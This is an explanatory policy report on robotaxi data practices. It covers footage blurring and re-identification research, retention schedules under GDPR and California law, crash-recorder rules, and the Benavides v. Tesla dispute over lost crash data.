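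Studies of whole-body blurring gave contradictory results. Chen and colleagues still matched 78.7% of people after a heavy blur. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) matched 62.4% of people in the original images, but only 9.4% after blurring and 16.9% after replacing the bodies with synthetic ones. The two teams used different images, blur settings and matching programs, so an operator has to test its own footage rather than rely on either figure.

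Aufschläger and colleagues also looked for identifying details that detectors for people and plates ignore. In 1,525 street images, their system flagged 1,107 such details, mostly vehicle markings and written signs. Nobody had checked those findings against human judgment, but someone could clearly trace a van's driver through the firm's name on the van.

Blurred footage can expose groups as well as individuals. Franchi and colleagues analysed over 25 million dashcam images of New York in which the provider had obscured pedestrians. A model they trained to find food trucks processed the whole collection in 36 hours on one graphics card. They also mapped where delivery riders gather at lunchtime, using a model whose detections were right about 70% of the time. The police could use such maps against unlicensed vendors without knowing their names.

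Place and time can identify people even without images. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. One known place and time was enough to single out about 13% of them, and two were enough for about 97%. A larger dataset adds little protection. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known places and times would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

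Removing user IDs so that a person's trips are no longer linked does not fully solve the problem either. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) tested trips with no user ID and found that, for the most exposed quarter of people in one dataset, four random points were enough to recover 86% of their trips on average, with few false matches.

A single robotaxi ride produces two points, the pickup and the drop-off. Most passengers leave far fewer points in a robotaxi company's records than in a dataset that follows them all day, so the published rates may not apply directly. Putting a name to a record that has been singled out also takes outside knowledge, such as having seen a colleague get out of the car at nine.

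If an exterior camera films a passenger walking away, the operator can use the clip's time and position to find the trip in its own records, even if software has blurred the passenger's face. Before giving clips to a training team, the operator could remove account and trip codes, replace the exact time with a broader label such as "weekday morning", and remove the location if the model does not need it.

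### What happens to the originals

An operator that says it blurs faces may blur only the copies that leave the company. This protects little if the originals remain easy to open. Anyone judging an operator should ask whether it keeps unblurred originals, who can open them and when it destroys them.

Mapillary's *Updating our Street Level Image Privacy Blurring* (2020) explains that the street-imagery service used to keep unblurred images for up to six months, partly to improve its blurring software and partly so that contributors could undo mistakes. Mapillary then stopped keeping them, so engineers can no longer use those originals to retrain the software on faces it missed.

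It also matters whether footage is blurred before or after it is labelled. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a project on Indian traffic cameras, the team blurred faces and plates only after annotators had labelled the images, so the annotators worked on the originals. Outside contractors who label a fleet's footage may also see it unblurred. Uber's partners, as noted earlier, receive street footage with faces unblurred.

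Waymo tells Europeans that it does not publish its data about passers-by, but its privacy policy does not mention blurring. A better rule would require the operator to blur footage on arrival, keep originals only for listed purposes such as crash investigation, and set a destruction date for each. Encryption can support such a rule because, as Pape and colleagues point out, a company that issues decryption keys by purpose can monitor who receives them.

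### Legal grounds for training in Europe

Operators cannot ask every passer-by for consent, so in Europe they usually rely on legitimate interests. An operator must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh it against the interests of the people filmed. The second step depends on technical evidence. If a model learns to detect pedestrians equally well from blurred faces, the operator will struggle to show that it needs unblurred ones. It has a better argument for using unblurred faces to train software that detects the direction of a pedestrian's gaze.

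In its European notice, Waymo relies on legitimate interests for mapping and for testing and improving its vehicles. For research and developing new products, it relies on consent "where legally required" and otherwise on legitimate interests. Training a pedestrian detector could fall under either category, and the notice does not list model training as a separate purpose, so readers cannot tell when Waymo would ask for consent. The company says it has carried out a balancing test and offers more information about it on request.

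Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone do not justify processing special categories of data, which include data revealing health or religion. Street footage can show a person in a wheelchair or a crowd leaving a mosque. A picture of a face counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. An operator that never runs face recognition therefore avoids processing biometric data, but its engineers can still create sensitive data if they select people by disability or religious dress when searching footage for training examples.

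Passers-by are also in a weak position to challenge any of this, and may not even know which company's car has passed them. *Third Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) uses the example of vehicles' exterior sensors to argue that most privacy laws assume a one-to-one relationship and so fail to capture all the interests of third parties.

### The dispute over cabin footage

In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased page in Waymo's app. It described using interior camera data linked to riders' identities to train generative AI, and sharing data to personalise adverts, with a way to opt out. Waymo said the page contained placeholder text that did not reflect its plans, and denied intending to use cabin footage for advertising. It also promised the opt-out from data collection for machine learning mentioned earlier.

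Waymo's August 2026 policy does not mention an opt-out from training, though the app may have a separate setting for it. Under the policy, riders can edit or delete their account and limit the phone's location data, and American riders can opt out of the sale and sharing of their data for advertising. Riders in Europe can also withdraw consent or object to certain uses.

The policy also leaves the advertising question more open than the company's denial did. It lists camera recordings among the sources of inferences that Waymo uses to personalise adverts. This does not show that Waymo uses cabin video in that way, but does not rule it out. A clear rule would state separately whether the company uses cabin video for training, for which models, and whether it first removes the link to the account.

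An opt-out also has to cover everyone in the car. If the person who booked the ride opts out but a companion has no account, the operator should exclude the whole clip. The operator should apply the opt-out before copying footage into a training set, because removing footage later is much harder.

### South Korea's exemptions and the EU's proposals

South Korea allows some companies to develop driving software with unblurred street video. Since 2024, its Personal Information Protection Commission has granted exemptions to individual companies, provided they restrict access and take other security measures. In November 2025, the government announced plans to permit this more broadly for autonomous driving research. Anyone relying on the broader permission should check whether the legal changes have taken effect and what conditions apply.

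Supporters of raw video argue that blurring hides useful cues such as gaze. The tests on heads and poses support this argument, but the results for detecting people do not. Synthetic heads also recover part of what blurring removes. An exemption limited to tasks that need visible faces would fit this evidence better than a general permission to use raw video.

The European Commission's November 2025 package would change the GDPR's definition of personal data and state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people could object without giving a reason. The package would also create a limited exception for special-category data that remains in training sets despite efforts to keep it out, which could help an operator whose footage happens to show a hospital entrance. The European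 Parliament and the member states can change or reject these provisions, so a company should check their current status before relying on them.

### Deleting a clip after training

Deleting a clip and all its copies prevents anyone from watching it, leaking it or training on it again, but it does not change a model that has already been trained on it. During training, each clip slightly adjusts the model's weights, and those adjustments mix with the effects of millions of other examples, so an engineer cannot isolate the clip's effect and subtract it.

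The surest way to remove a clip's influence is to retrain the model without it, but that takes a lot of computation for a single request. One method reduces the work by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a clip then requires retraining only one model, or 5% of the work. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, since ten clips chosen at random would affect about eight of the 20 parts. Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished weights to counteract a clip, but it is hard to prove that no trace of it remains.

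The privacy risk of training on footage depends on what the model produces. A pedestrian detector returns boxes and labels, so it is unlikely to reveal a face. A model that generates video is riskier, because researchers have recovered close copies of training pictures from image generators. *CityRAG* (2026) describes a model trained on Street View images to generate video of real cities. The team received the images with faces and plates already blurred and never had access to the originals. They acknowledge that their precautions cannot remove all sensitive information, and say they will monitor requests to take down published videos, though taking down a video would not change the model.

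The law can apply to a trained model as well as to the footage. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete models it had built with users' pictures. These remedies are for unlawful conduct, however, and an ordinary deletion request will rarely force a company to destroy a model.

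A fleet's rules can still require the operator to record which clips trained which model. The operator can then leave deleted clips out of the next full training run and set a date for retiring the older model. When someone asks for footage to be deleted, the operator should say whether it has already trained a model on that footage, so that the person does not assume that deletion undoes the training.

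## Setting how long each kind of data is kept

Few passers-by will ask an operator to delete a clip of them, because they do not know it exists. They depend on the operator to delete it unprompted, on a date the operator has set in advance. A promise to keep data "as long as necessary" sets no date, so a fleet's rules need to state how long each kind of data is kept and why.

### How to set a period

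An operator starts by listing every kind of data it holds, including inferences. For each kind, it writes down a purpose, checks whether any law sets a minimum retention period, and chooses the shortest period that serves the purpose. It then specifies the event that starts the period and defines the exceptions for legal holds.

Stating the purpose takes the most work. Waymo's older help page, for example, lists five purposes for cabin footage, and each needs a different retention period. Footage for checking that a car is clean is needed only until the next inspection, probably less than a day. Finding lost items requires keeping it for a few days, since a rider who has left a phone behind will usually notice by then. Emergency help uses live video, while enforcing the house rules requires footage until the rider has had a chance to dispute a charge.

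The fifth purpose, improving the product, has no natural end. If the operator sets one retention period for all cabin footage, this purpose will determine it, and the operator will keep footage of every ride for years because a few clips might help engineers. The operator can avoid this by deleting ordinary footage after, say, two weeks and copying the few clips engineers need to a separate collection with its own deletion date.

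Legal minimums tend to cover specific records. California's passenger carriers must keep vehicle inspection records for three years, as Zoox (2025) noted in a request to the state's Public Utilities Commission. California also requires operators to keep certain crash data for three years. Once the operator knows the minimum, if there is one, the period follows:

**period = the longer of the legal minimum and the shortest time that serves the purpose**

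When a retention period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a rider takes one trip in January 2026 and closes the account in January 2036. If a two-year period starts when the trip ends, the operator deletes the trip record in January 2028. If it starts when the account closes, the operator keeps the record until January 2038. For footage, the period should start at recording, because if it starts at upload or copying, every new copy gets a new period.

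For legal holds, the rules should state who can impose one, how to describe the data it covers and how often someone must check whether it is still needed. A hold on 40 seconds of video from one car should not stop deletion across the fleet. When the hold ends, the original period still counts:

**deletion date = the later of (start + period) and the end of the hold**

### Storage limitation and the duty to disclose

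The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The company must be able to show that it complies, so an operator that keeps cabin footage for six months needs a written reason for that period. A company can also comply by anonymising the data.

The principle has an exception for data that a company processes solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. Under Britain's amended definition of scientific research, a developer of driving software could use the exception to justify keeping a library of street scenes for longer. It could not easily justify keeping footage that it also uses to settle disputes, because it would not be processing that footage solely for research.

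The GDPR also requires a company to tell people how long it will keep their data or, if that is not possible, what criteria it will use to decide. In their 2018 transparency guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that people should be able to work out the period for their own data, and that a general statement that data will be kept as long as necessary is not enough.

The California Consumer Privacy Act similarly requires a business to state, at or before collection, how long it intends to keep each category of personal information. If the business cannot give a period, it must give the criteria it will use to set one. The act also forbids the business from keeping the information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed, but it does not set a number of days either.

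### How Waymo's policy measures up

Under the August 2026 policy, Waymo keeps information it associates with an account, such as name, email and trip history, while the account "remains active". It may also keep certain information for investigations, fraud prevention and product improvement, in addition to the legal duties and disputes mentioned earlier, but for no longer than "reasonably necessary". The section for California residents repeats this wording.

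The rule for account data at least names an event, but the policy does not define "active". Someone who took a single ride and never deleted the account cannot tell whether Waymo still counts it as active. Running an account also does not seem to require the exact pickup address of a trip from five years ago. Some riders like to look up old trips, but Waymo could let them choose to keep that history.

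Waymo's policy gives no retention period for video. Its California section lists 11 categories of personal information, one of which includes cabin video, and applies the same retention criteria to all of them. A rider cannot tell from those criteria whether Waymo keeps the video for a week or a year. This falls short of the European guidelines and probably of California's duty, since that duty applies to each category. Even if Waymo needs to keep video of disputed rides longer, it could publish an ordinary period and list the exceptions.

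Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, told riders in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* that it ordinarily stored cabin video "for short periods of time" and kept it longer for legal duties and disputes. That wording separates the ordinary case from the exceptions, but "short" could mean a day or three months.

Tesla instead limits what it collects. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the cabin camera and sound detection are off by default until needed, for example when a rider asks for support or in an emergency. If the camera stays off, there is no video to delete, which protects passengers better than any retention period. But if a passenger slashes a seat while the camera is off, Tesla may have no video of it.

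### The San Francisco burglary

In January 2026, a man rode in a Waymo to Hot 8 Yoga, a studio in San Francisco's Marina District. The car waited while he took an armful of clothes, then drove him away. Maxwell's *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods* (2026) reported that the theft took less than three minutes. Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* reported that the studio had footage of the car dropping him off and waiting.

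The police did not file a search warrant until April. It covered the account details and the video from inside and outside the car, but Waymo had already deleted the cabin footage. The exterior video showed only blurred faces, and neither the account nor the credit card led to a suspect. Carscoops suggests that the thief may have used stolen credentials or a burner phone. "I would think it would be easier to solve in a Waymo," the detective, Sergeant Tim Faye, told the *San Francisco Chronicle*. In early June the police were still looking for the thief.

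Reports differ on why the faces were blurred. Paul's *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* attributes the blurring to data privacy laws but does not name one. Carscoops says Waymo's exterior cameras always blur faces. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Robotaxi Helped A Burglar Escape, And Police Still Have No Suspect* quotes the *Chronicle*'s phrase "blurred for privacy reasons", which fits either explanation.

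Company policy is the more likely reason for the blurring. California's privacy act does not require companies to blur faces in street footage, and does not prevent them from complying with a warrant. Waymo also sends a blurred clip of about 30 seconds to people in Britain who ask for exterior footage of themselves, which suggests that blurring is its general practice. None of the reports establishes whether Waymo still had unblurred originals in April.

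The reports give only the months, so the police could have waited anywhere from 60 to 119 days. Waymo therefore kept this cabin footage for less than four months. If it deletes such footage on a schedule, it could publish the schedule so that detectives know how quickly they must request it. Criminals would know too, but they cannot control how soon the police make a request.

Waymo would have had to keep all cabin footage for 119 days to be sure of having the video when the warrant arrived. Compared with a 14-day period, that means storing 8.5 times as much video of people who have done nothing wrong. The studio's footage showed from the start that the thief had used a Waymo, so a quick request to set the clip aside would probably have saved it with almost no effect on other riders.

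### The police case for longer periods

The police have a better argument when nobody knows in time that a crime has occurred. California's legislature heard this argument in 2026 during a debate on automated number-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and store each plate with the time and place. Robotaxi cameras record much of the same information, so the retention periods proposed in that debate are a useful comparison.

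The bill SB 1013 would have barred public agencies from keeping plate data for more than 30 days unless the plate matched an authorised "hot list", such as a list of stolen cars. Agencies would have had 14 days from 1 January 2027 to delete older data, except matches and evidence in active cases, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2026). The table compares this limit with others in that analysis and in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2026).

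| Rule or practice | How long plate data stay |
|---|---|
| SB 1013 | 30 days without a match |
| Flock Safety, a supplier of plate readers | 30 days |
| California Highway Patrol | 60 days by law, longer for evidence and felony investigations |
| Template from the state's justice department | 60 days to six months |
| Los Angeles police | Five years, with a supervisor's access only after two |

Many of the bill's opponents asked, "What happens if we find a body on day 31?" The governor had made a similar point in 2025 when he vetoed an earlier bill with a 60-day limit. He wrote that police working on a cold case may not realise they need plate data until the period is over.

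The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the opponents had supplied no figures on how many older cases such data had helped solve. It added that the same reasoning could justify almost any surveillance, since any record might help with some crime. Keeping data longer also gives people more of it to misuse. The committee cited an investigation that found 20 cases of officers using plate readers to track partners, former partners or strangers they were attracted to.

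One of the committee's figures is less persuasive than it looks. Of the 320 million images Los Angeles had stored, only 400,000, or about 0.1%, matched a hot list when the camera took them. But the police want old images because a plate that was of no interest when photographed may matter to an investigation months later. A better measure would be how often detectives searched for an old image and found something useful, but neither side provided it.

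In September 2026 California failed for the fifth year in a row to enact rules on plate readers, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). The 30-day limit is therefore not law, and would have applied only to public agencies. But the state's existing plate-reader law also covers private operators. It defines a plate-reader system as a searchable database of plates that software has read from camera images. A robotaxi company that made its footage searchable by plate would probably fall under that definition, and would then have to publish how long it keeps the data and how it decides when to destroy them.

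A fleet operator can collect the evidence that the Californian debate lacked by noting the age of the footage each time someone asks for it. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests in a year from police, insurers and riders, with 150 arriving within 14 days of the recording, 180 within 30 days and 195 within 120 days. Keeping footage for 30 days instead of 14 would roughly double the amount stored and let the operator meet 30 more requests. Keeping it for 120 days instead of 30 would quadruple the amount stored and let the operator meet only 15 more.

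The count has to include requests that came too late, or the current period will seem long enough. The count also doesn't measure how much each request matters, and one of the last 15 may concern a murder. Even so, an operator with these figures can weigh the number of cases against the amount of footage. Keeping footage for 120 days would help few cold cases anyway, since many are years old.

### A register open to the regulator

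Outsiders can judge an operator's retention periods only if they can see them. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2023), a report TRL prepared for Britain's Department for Transport, proposes that operators keep a register of every kind of data their vehicles gather. Each entry would describe the data and record whether they are personal or anonymised at collection, whose consent the operator has and how long it keeps them. The operator would have to show the register to the automated vehicle regulator on request and tell the public how long it keeps camera footage.

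The GDPR already requires most companies to keep a record of how they process personal data, with time limits for erasure where possible, and to show it to the data protection authority on request. Chapman's register would also cover non-personal data and would be open to the vehicle regulator, which needs to know what evidence should exist after a crash. The register would contain only what the operator writes in it, so the regulator would still need to check some entries against the servers.

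The report also suggests periods for different purposes:

| Purpose or data | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate driving decisions | Much less than an hour | No further use after the decision |
| Surveillance camera footage | 31 days, longer only if necessary and proportionate | Recommendation for CCTV |
| Improving the driving software | As short as possible, perhaps a few years | Depends on the work |
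| Record of automated driving | 39 months (Law Commission's figure) | Three years for injury claims, plus three months |
| Safety monitoring and incident data | Seven years | Six years for most other claims, plus one to investigate |

These are proposals. The UK GDPR contains no 31-day threshold, although the report's list of recommendations presents the figure as a threshold under the "UK GDPR requirements". The report's discussion of surveillance cameras treats it as a recommendation.

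Chapman justifies keeping monitoring data for seven years partly by arguing that they contain little personal information. Yet the fields he lists for a risky event include its latitude and longitude and, if the car records it, the size of each occupant. An operator could match the place and time to a trip record, as it can with a video clip. An operator that keeps such data for seven years should break the link to the trip much earlier, unless there is a claim.

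### A worked schedule

The schedule below applies the procedure to an imaginary robotaxi fleet in California. A statute or regulation sets the periods marked "Law", while the operator chose those marked "Judgement" and must be able to defend them. Fleets elsewhere would need to replace the Californian legal minimums with those that apply to them.

| Data | Clock starts | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
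| Full sensor log in the car | Recording | 1 day, with a reduced version for 7 days | Judgement: people may report minor incidents late |
| Exterior sound | Recording | Seconds, in the car only | Judgement: the car needs it only to detect sirens |
| Uploaded exterior clips, blurred, with lidar and radar | Recording | 30 days | Judgement: engineers need time to review them |
| Unblurred originals of those clips | Recording | 7 days | Judgement: staff need time to check the blurring |
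| Scenes for training and testing | Recording | 3 years, with a yearly review | Judgement: new software needs old test scenes |
| Crash data | Collision | 3 years | Law for the data the rule covers, judgement for the rest |
| Driving-software log without a crash | Recording | 90 days | Judgement: engineers compare software versions |
| Remote assistant's video | End of session | 30 days | Judgement: supervisors review the advice |
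| Cabin footage and audio, ordinary ride | End of ride | 14 days | Judgement: lost property and most complaints |
| Cabin footage and audio, open dispute or police inquiry | Case closes | 30 days | Judgement: time for an appeal |
| Trip record with name and exact addresses | End of ride | 1 year | Judgement: refunds and complaints, unless carrier rules set a longer minimum |
| Payment record | End of tax year | As tax law requires | Law |
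| Phone location outside rides | Collection | 1 day | Judgement: finding a nearby car |
| Inferences | End of the ride they come from | 1 year, like the trip record | Judgement: they reveal the same habits |
| Account details | Closure, or 2 years without a ride | 30 days | Judgement: time to reverse a mistake |
| Vehicle inspection record | Inspection | 3 years | Law |

An operator using this schedule would also have deleted the cabin footage of the San Francisco thief before the warrant arrived in April. If the police or the studio had called within two weeks of the theft, the operator would have treated the footage as part of an open inquiry and kept it until 30 days after the case closed. The operator would still have had the trip record in April, although the account produced no useful leads.

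## Recording a crash and preserving the evidence

The schedule above keeps crash data for three years, but a crash recorder can miss a collision, and a file can be lost or destroyed after it is recorded. In a Florida case that ended in a $243 million verdict, the car sent its crash file to the manufacturer within minutes, but the victims' lawyers did not obtain the data until more than five years later.

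### How a crash recorder works

The recorder detects a collision by measuring how much speed the car loses in a fraction of a second:

**change in speed = average deceleration × time**

The American rule for ordinary crash recorders sets the threshold at a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Full braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, slows a car by only 4.3 km/h in that time, so an emergency stop falls below the threshold. A firing airbag also triggers the recorder.

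This threshold works for collisions between cars but not for most collisions with pedestrians. If a two-tonne car travelling at 30 km/h hits a person weighing 75 kilograms, the car slows by only about 1.1 km/h. The person may die without the recorder saving anything. A robotaxi therefore needs other triggers, such as a pressure sensor in the bumper, a camera track that ends at the car's outline, or a report from a passenger or remote assistant. The operator can make these triggers sensitive, because a false alarm uses only a little storage.

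When a trigger fires, the recorder marks that moment as time zero, protects the data already in the rolling buffer and continues recording for a set time. It then copies everything to memory that keeps its contents without power and locks the file. Because a crash can cut power from the vehicle's battery, the recorder needs a capacitor or small backup battery to finish writing.

The recorder can also calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so an investigator can check whether the file shown in court matches the one saved at the roadside. A matching hash does not prove that the original recording was complete.

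### Ordinary recorders and records of automated driving

The ordinary crash recorder, called an event data recorder, is usually part of the airbag control unit. It saves the car's speed and braking, whether people wore seat belts and when the airbags fired. The United States does not require carmakers to fit one. If they do in a light vehicle that must have frontal airbags, a federal rule standardises the data, sets minimum requirements for the data to survive a crash and requires the carmaker to make a download tool commercially available, according to the Federal Register (2024).

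For vehicles made before 1 September 2027, the rule requires five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second, according to a copy published by CustomsMobile. The five-second length comes from recorders that General Motors designed in the late 1990s, when its engineers used the spare memory in an existing unit. The newer standard is 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Regulators can move the start date, so a company buying vehicles should check which standard applies to them.

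An event data recorder can show that a car braked too late, but not whether a person or a computer was driving. Another device, the data storage system for automated driving, records when the automated driving system was on and when it prompted a person to take over. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* lists the two devices separately, and a car can have both without saving any video.

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk, the event data recorder may save nothing, because the impact barely slows the car. The data storage system will confirm that the automated driving system was on, but that is already clear in a car with no driver. Only the sensor log can show whether the cyclist was visible to the cameras, and only the driving-software log can show whether the system classified the cyclist as a person. An operator therefore needs to save both logs after a crash, even where the law requires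 less.

### California's 30-second rule

California requires more than the federal rule does. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company that wants to deploy autonomous vehicles must certify that each one has a recorder for the automated driving system, separate from any other recorder the law requires.

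California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the recorder to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a car in autonomous mode collides with a vehicle, person or object. The data must cover every function the automated driving system controls. They must be read-only and stay in the recorder until someone extracts them with an external device, and the company must preserve them for three years after the collision.

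At 50 km/h, a 30-second recording covers about 417 metres of driving, compared with 69 metres for a five-second one. The longer recording is usually enough to show when a pedestrian came into view and how the car approached the crossing.

California's April 2025 draft rule would have made the data easier for outsiders to read by requiring that a "commercially available tool" be able to retrieve them (California DMV, 2025). The December revision replaced that phrase with a reference to an external device "capable of downloading and storing the data" (California DMV, 2025). The adopted rule keeps the December wording, so summaries that still mention a commercially available tool are wrong.

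The change matters because the manufacturer may be the only one with a suitable device. The federal rule lets a crash victim's engineer buy a tool to read an ordinary event data recorder, but under California's rule the engineer may need the manufacturer's help to read the sensor data, and perhaps its software to interpret them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the amendment only as aligning the provision with the department's rules for test vehicles.

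Three years will normally be long enough for an adult's injury claim, because California generally gives injured adults two years to sue. For children, the two years usually start at 18. If a robotaxi injures a ten-year-old, the company could delete the data when the child is 13, seven years before the deadline to sue. An operator should keep the data longer when it knows a child was hurt.

### What the rule misses

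The 30-second rule sets no minimum for recording after impact, although what the car does next can cause the worst injuries. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A recording that ended at impact would not have shown the dragging.

The recorder rule also does not cover near misses, such as when a robotaxi swerves and a cyclist falls without touching it, because there is no collision. Companies must report certain hard-braking events to the DMV, but the rule does not require them to keep the sensor data. The DMV dropped a proposal to make companies describe the cause of each braking event because compiling the descriptions by hand would take too much work.

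Another gap arises because the rule applies only when the car is in autonomous mode. If a person takes control one second before impact, a company could argue that the rule does not apply. The federal crash-reporting order avoids this problem by covering crashes in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. An operator can use the same test for its recorders.

The rule also covers sensor data, but it does not clearly cover the software's decisions. A camera recording may show a child at the kerb but not whether the car detected the child, predicted that the child would step into the road, or ignored the warning. Engineers could run the recording through the software again, but the result may differ if they don't have the exact version, map and settings the car used. The operator should therefore save these with the recording, along with any messages from a remote assistant.

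A California Senate bill, SB 1246, would have filled the gap in data after impact. As introduced on 19 February 2026, it required sensor data from at least 45 seconds before and after a collision, "whenever feasible", according to LegiList's *SB 1246* (2026). The qualification makes sense because a crash can destroy the sensors.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) lists the provisions of the bill's 24 March version, and the proposed longer recording is no longer among them. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no change to the recorder, so the minimum remains 30 seconds before a collision. Companies will instead have to keep data on how they respond to crashes, blocked roads and fleet-wide failures, and send it to the DMV every quarter.

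Because crashes are rare, the longer recording would add little to storage costs. Ninety seconds take up about 1.3 gigabytes at the lowest data rate used earlier, 53 gigabytes an hour, and 35 gigabytes at 1.4 terabytes an hour. A longer clip shows more passers-by, but the operator can limit who opens it. An operator could reasonably save the 45 seconds before the impact and keep recording until the car has been stationary for several minutes or loses power.

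### How recorder rules compare

The table compares California's rule with the federal, UN, Chinese and German rules. The UN rule is Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Anyone relying on the UN, Chinese or German rows should check them against the current official texts.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Duration | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | Sudden change in speed, or a firing airbag | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | 5 seconds before the crash, 20 under the newer standard | Owner or lessee; others generally need consent or a court order |
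| California | Collision in autonomous mode | Sensor data | At least 30 seconds before; kept for 3 years | Not specified |
| UN Regulation 157 | Switching on or off, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, detected collision, serious fault | Type of event, time, software version | Single entries, with room for at least 2,500 | National law decides |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Collisions and set events, such as switching the system on | State of the vehicle and the automated driving system | Varies with the event | Other Chinese laws decide |
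| Germany's Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Change of control, takeover request, technical fault | Position and time | Kept for 6 months, or 3 years after an accident | Traffic authorities on request; people with a related legal claim |

The UN regulation and section 63a mainly address who was driving. They suit a private car whose owner reads emails on the motorway and takes over when asked. In a robotaxi, the automated driving system drives the whole trip, so a record of changes in control would be almost empty and would do little to explain a crash.

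Germany has a separate provision for driverless vehicles, section 1g of the same act. It requires the vehicle's keeper to store data, including the car's position, speed and software status, after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and when a human supervisor intervenes. Unlike California's rule, it covers a cyclist who falls without being touched by the car, but it does not require the keeper to store the camera footage that would show why the car swerved.

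None of these minimums would satisfy every investigator. A company that operates in several countries could combine them by recording the sensor data California requires and the control changes the UN requires, and by letting near-accidents trigger a recording, as Germany requires. It would then apply each country's retention period and access rules separately.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it. McGee looked away to pick up a dropped phone, and the car ran off the end of the road into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

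Within about three minutes of the crash, the Tesla combined its video, data from its internal networks and the event data recorder's readings into one file and sent it to the company, according to a chronology that Electrek (2025) compiled from the trial transcript. The file's name included the words "airbag-deployment", which probably identifies the trigger.

After Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the file, the car "unlinked" its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui explain in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that this standard practice marked the copy for deletion. Unlinking generally removes a file from the computer's index but leaves the contents in place until new data overwrite them.

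About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a company lawyer had arranged a meeting. One computer ran the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and contained the crash file. A technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla and copied data to a thumb drive. Riso testified that, before handing back the drive, the technician told him the data were corrupted.

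The technician later said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching on such a computer starts automatic processes, including software updates, that can overwrite evidence.

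Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the crash data. They tried for years to get the data, and in 2024 they were preparing for trial without it. Then they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that this could destroy the file. The two sides eventually agreed on a method for extracting the data.

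In October 2024, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports on a webinar in which Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained how an engineer might recover such data. Koopman had no direct knowledge of this recovery and spoke from his experience of similar work.

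The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected. In the video shown to the jury, the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked truck. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. In that time, an ordinary recorder taking two readings a second would have recorded speed and braking about four times, but would not have shown that the car had detected anyone.

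Both sides used the video. According to Fortune's (2025) report on the trial's opening, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn the driver, and that Tesla should have prevented the system from working on such roads. Tesla replied that it instructs drivers in its manuals to be ready to take over at all times. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video proved McGee had time to react, and that the company would therefore "never think about hiding" it.

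Smith described Tesla's handling of the data as "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Tesla said it had been unable to find the file and later discovered that the file had been on its servers all along. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Both accounts could be true if another copy survived, but neither Thadani and Siddiqui nor Electrek establishes that one did.

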